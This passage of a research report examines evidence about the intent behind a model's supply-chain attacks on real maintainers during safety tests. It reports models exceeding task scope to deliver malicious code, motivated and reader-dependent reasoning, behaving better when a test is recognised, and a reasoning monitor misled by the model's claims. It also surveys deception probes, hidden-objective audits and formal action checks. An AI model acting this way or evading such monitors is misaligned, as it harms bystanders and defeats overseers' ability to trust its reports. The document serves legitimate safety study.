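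Anthropic ran its own replays, again without real internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports the rates.

| Start of the replay | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run (Anthropic) | None | Began the attack in 83% |
| Early in the run (Anthropic) | The model's own reasoning notes possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
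| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | None | Stopped in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | The record shows that the developers are real | Stopped in 5% |
| Just before the malicious change (AISI) | 16 statements that the maintainer is real | Continued in 100% |
| Just before the malicious change (AISI) | The same, plus an instruction not to attack | Continued in 12% |

The early replays suggest that recognising the harm could have prevented the attack. Once the attack was under way, the same information made almost no difference, which Anthropic attributes to a kind of momentum. If an honest mistake about the maintainer were the whole explanation, correcting it should have stopped the attack. But the early and later replays are not fully comparable, because the early edit changed the model's own reasoning while the later ones changed the facts it was given.

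Anthropic had found a similar pattern in a different incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic reported that in replays of that run, a reminder of the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

### Four kinds of evidence about intent

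The agent's actions are the firmest evidence, because the logs record them regardless of what the model writes about itself. They refute the narrow premise that Mythos 5 would not attack uninvolved people to complete a task, but they do not show why it did so. Behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved for people. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably biased towards completing its assigned task, but they describe this as difficult to analyse. It is not known whether the model had any further aim.

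A second source is the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, often called its chain of thought. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the replays in which it continued the attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The model often also wrote that the target was simulated. Written reasoning can leave out what determined an action, so a model that did not mention harm may still have recognized it.

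A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic used the software-library incident to test a monitor that reads this reasoning after a run. The monitor would have missed the attack because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour, and they do not depend on the model's explanation.

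For a third kind of evidence, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 directly whether the maintainer was real. It often gave invalid reasons for answering no. In 90% of its answers, it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the project was part of the exercise.

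All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer such reasons, so a lack of ability does not explain the errors. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning", and the software-library incident supports their interpretation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from that run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

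But the answers depend on how the question is worded. When asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models answered that it would in situations where they frequently attacked. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. In the software-library incident, describing a question as a private note that the operators would not read raised the share of answers acknowledging possible harm from 13% to 27%. At least some answers therefore depend on who might read them, so a monitor cannot simply treat them as reports of what the model believes.

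The fourth source is the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while it processes text. Anthropic used two tools on the activations from the software-library incident. One describes them in ordinary language, and the other measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually precede a given word. The results weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. The first tool's descriptions can include invented details and the second gives only scores for single words, so Anthropic trusts both less than the model's written reasoning and answers. This evidence also comes from a different run, so it does not settle whether Mythos 5 recognised the maintainer in AISI's test as real.

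### Why fewer attacks may not mean better aims

To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, several times each. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also examined the reasons models wrote down for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
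|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models never attempted a delivery, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because three-quarters of its runs hit a length limit before the exercise ended.

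The newer models Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 attacked far less often than Mythos 5. They also wrote more often that the exercise might be a test of their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as intended. In tests it recognises, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would attack as rarely as one that behaves well everywhere.

Suppose a model recognises 95% of exercises as tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in 20% of the rest. Its overall attack rate would be 1% (0.05 × 20%), the same as Opus 5's. On real tasks that it did not mistake for tests, it would attack 20% of the time.

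Researchers could limit the count to runs in which the model wrote nothing about being tested, but few such runs may remain. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, which suggests a true rate of at most about 1% in these exercises if the runs were independent. If it had recognised 270 of them as tests, the other 30 would be consistent with a rate as high as about 10%. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time.

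Some models suspect that their surroundings are simulated. This could make a test overstate the danger, because a model may attack a target it takes for a simulation and spare a real one. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models, but the comparison is uncertain because the model may have taken its targets for simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues still treat such attacks as important evidence, since Mythos 5 also called real people simulated.

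Anthropic suggests that better training may explain the improvement in its newer models, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the tests. Anthropic has some direct evidence for its explanation, because adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation. However, the rate of harmful actions varies greatly with the test. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of the software-library incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

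### A probe for deception

A detector that worked directly on activations would not have to rely on what a model writes. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With h for the list of activations at one word or part of a word, w for the list of weights and b for a constant, the probe's score is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Researchers collect activations from text they have labelled honest or deceptive and choose w and b so that p is close to 1 for the deceptive text and close to 0 for the honest text. In practice h has thousands of entries, but if it had only two, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −1, the sum would be 1.5 and the score p would be 0.82. The score for a whole response is the average of the scores for its words.

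In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. One set of training examples came from telling the model to be honest or dishonest, and another from simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly in a safety evaluation.

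The probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets on the ranking score used for the underwater vehicle's monitors, where guessing gives 0.5. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses caused a false alarm, it detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider these results promising but not enough for a robust defence.

If deception is rare, most of the probe's alarms are false, as with rare machine faults. For example, if 100 in a million responses are deceptive, fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct. The probe could still select responses for a closer check, as long as that check can determine which ones are deceptive.

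### Error rates without certain examples

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) base their main objection on that proviso in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest to measure a detector's error rate, and the paper argues that such examples are currently lacking. A false statement is not enough to show deception, because the model may be mistaken. A model that lies because its user told it to may have different activations from one that deceives its user for an aim of its own.

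Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer was simulated. The claim was false and the reasons for it were poor, but it is hard to tell whether it was a lie, a biased conclusion or an ordinary error. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading when it made similar claims in the software-library incident.

Suppose researchers have 100 such claims and a detector flags 60. If all 100 are lies, the detector has missed 40%. If only the 60 flagged claims are lies, it has made no errors. If only the other 40 are lies, it is wrong about every claim. The detector's scores are the same in all three cases. Conformal calibration cannot help either, because it requires past cases with correct labels.

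One reply is to create the missing examples by giving a model a hidden aim that the researchers already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used to train such models, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three discovered it. The fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or training data.

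Marks and colleagues had planted the aim, so they knew for certain which teams were right. But four attempts at finding one aim give only a rough success rate. That rate applies to other models only if aims that arise by accident in training are as easy to find as planted ones, and testing this would require confirmed examples of accidental aims. Smith and colleagues consider the proposed workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own.

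Anthropic's work in 2026 suggests another partial remedy, looking for answers that contradict each other. In the software-library replays, Mythos 5 sometimes admitted a small chance of real harm. When asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and insisted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. A detector that rates both as honest is therefore wrong at least once, and researchers can count such errors without knowing which answer was dishonest. The count is only a minimum number of misses. It also assumes that the second question did not change the model's view, although being challenged might well change it.

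### METR's review of the risk report

Developers have to judge the risk from their models despite these gaps. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October.

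METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on a premise about ability, which researchers can test by setting tasks, though a model might deliberately do badly. They can accept this premise without judging the models' aims, but it will stop being true as the models improve.

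METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and it thought monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version.

A low-risk rating is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have received it too. If the methods rate 90% of low-risk models and 80% of high-risk models as low risk, a low rating reduces a 10% chance of high risk only to about 9%. If they gave that rating to only 5% of high-risk models, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth without testing the methods on models whose true risk is known. The software-library incident supports METR's doubt, because Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment that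 severe.

### Checking actions outside the model

An operator can also check each action before it takes effect, without knowing the agent's aims. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) proposes doing this with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The checks cover the whole system, including the model, its tools, its permissions and the people who supervise it.

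In the scheme, each component has a condition that its state must always satisfy and a rule for how that state may change. It also votes on every proposed change. A supervising component, called a parent clock, allows a joint step only if all the components below it agree and the step satisfies the conditions they share. Parent clocks can have parents of their own, so the checks form a hierarchy. Gopinath proves that if every component and clock meets its own obligations, the hierarchy meets its overall specification. A version of the proof has been checked in Lean.

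That specification sets two bounds on behaviour:

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

L_system is the set of all behaviours the system can produce, L_min is the set it must be able to produce, and L_max is the set it is allowed to produce. The lower bound, L_min, is needed because a system that refused every task would satisfy the upper bound, L_max. Both bounds can hold only if L_min lies inside L_max, since a behaviour cannot be both required and forbidden.

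AISI's faulty instructions nearly broke this last condition. They required the agent to retrieve the data but prohibited the intended route, which Anthropic judged made success by permitted means "very difficult, if not impossible". Checking the two bounds before the run could have revealed the conflict without any evidence about the model's aims. During the run, a permissions check could have blocked every message to an account outside the exercise, whether or not the model believed the account's owner was simulated.

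The proof assumes that each component is faithful, meaning that it votes only for changes that obey its rule and keep its condition true. No proof exists that a language model's judgement is faithful in this sense, so a separate program would have to check the model's proposals and cast the vote. Gopinath has not yet built the network of communicating proof checkers. To rely on it, engineers would have to prove that the software and its effects on the outside world match the formal model used in the proof. For example, a checker may confirm that an agent has permission to send a file to an address, but a record of permissions does not show what the recipient will do with the file.

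A certificate also covers only the properties that people choose to include in the specification. If the specification allows code changes to a project, the checker needs a further rule to distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. An agent with an aim its operators would reject could propose only permitted steps for months, and its record would be identical to that of an agent without such an aim. If a series of permitted steps were enough to achieve the aim, the checker would approve every step.
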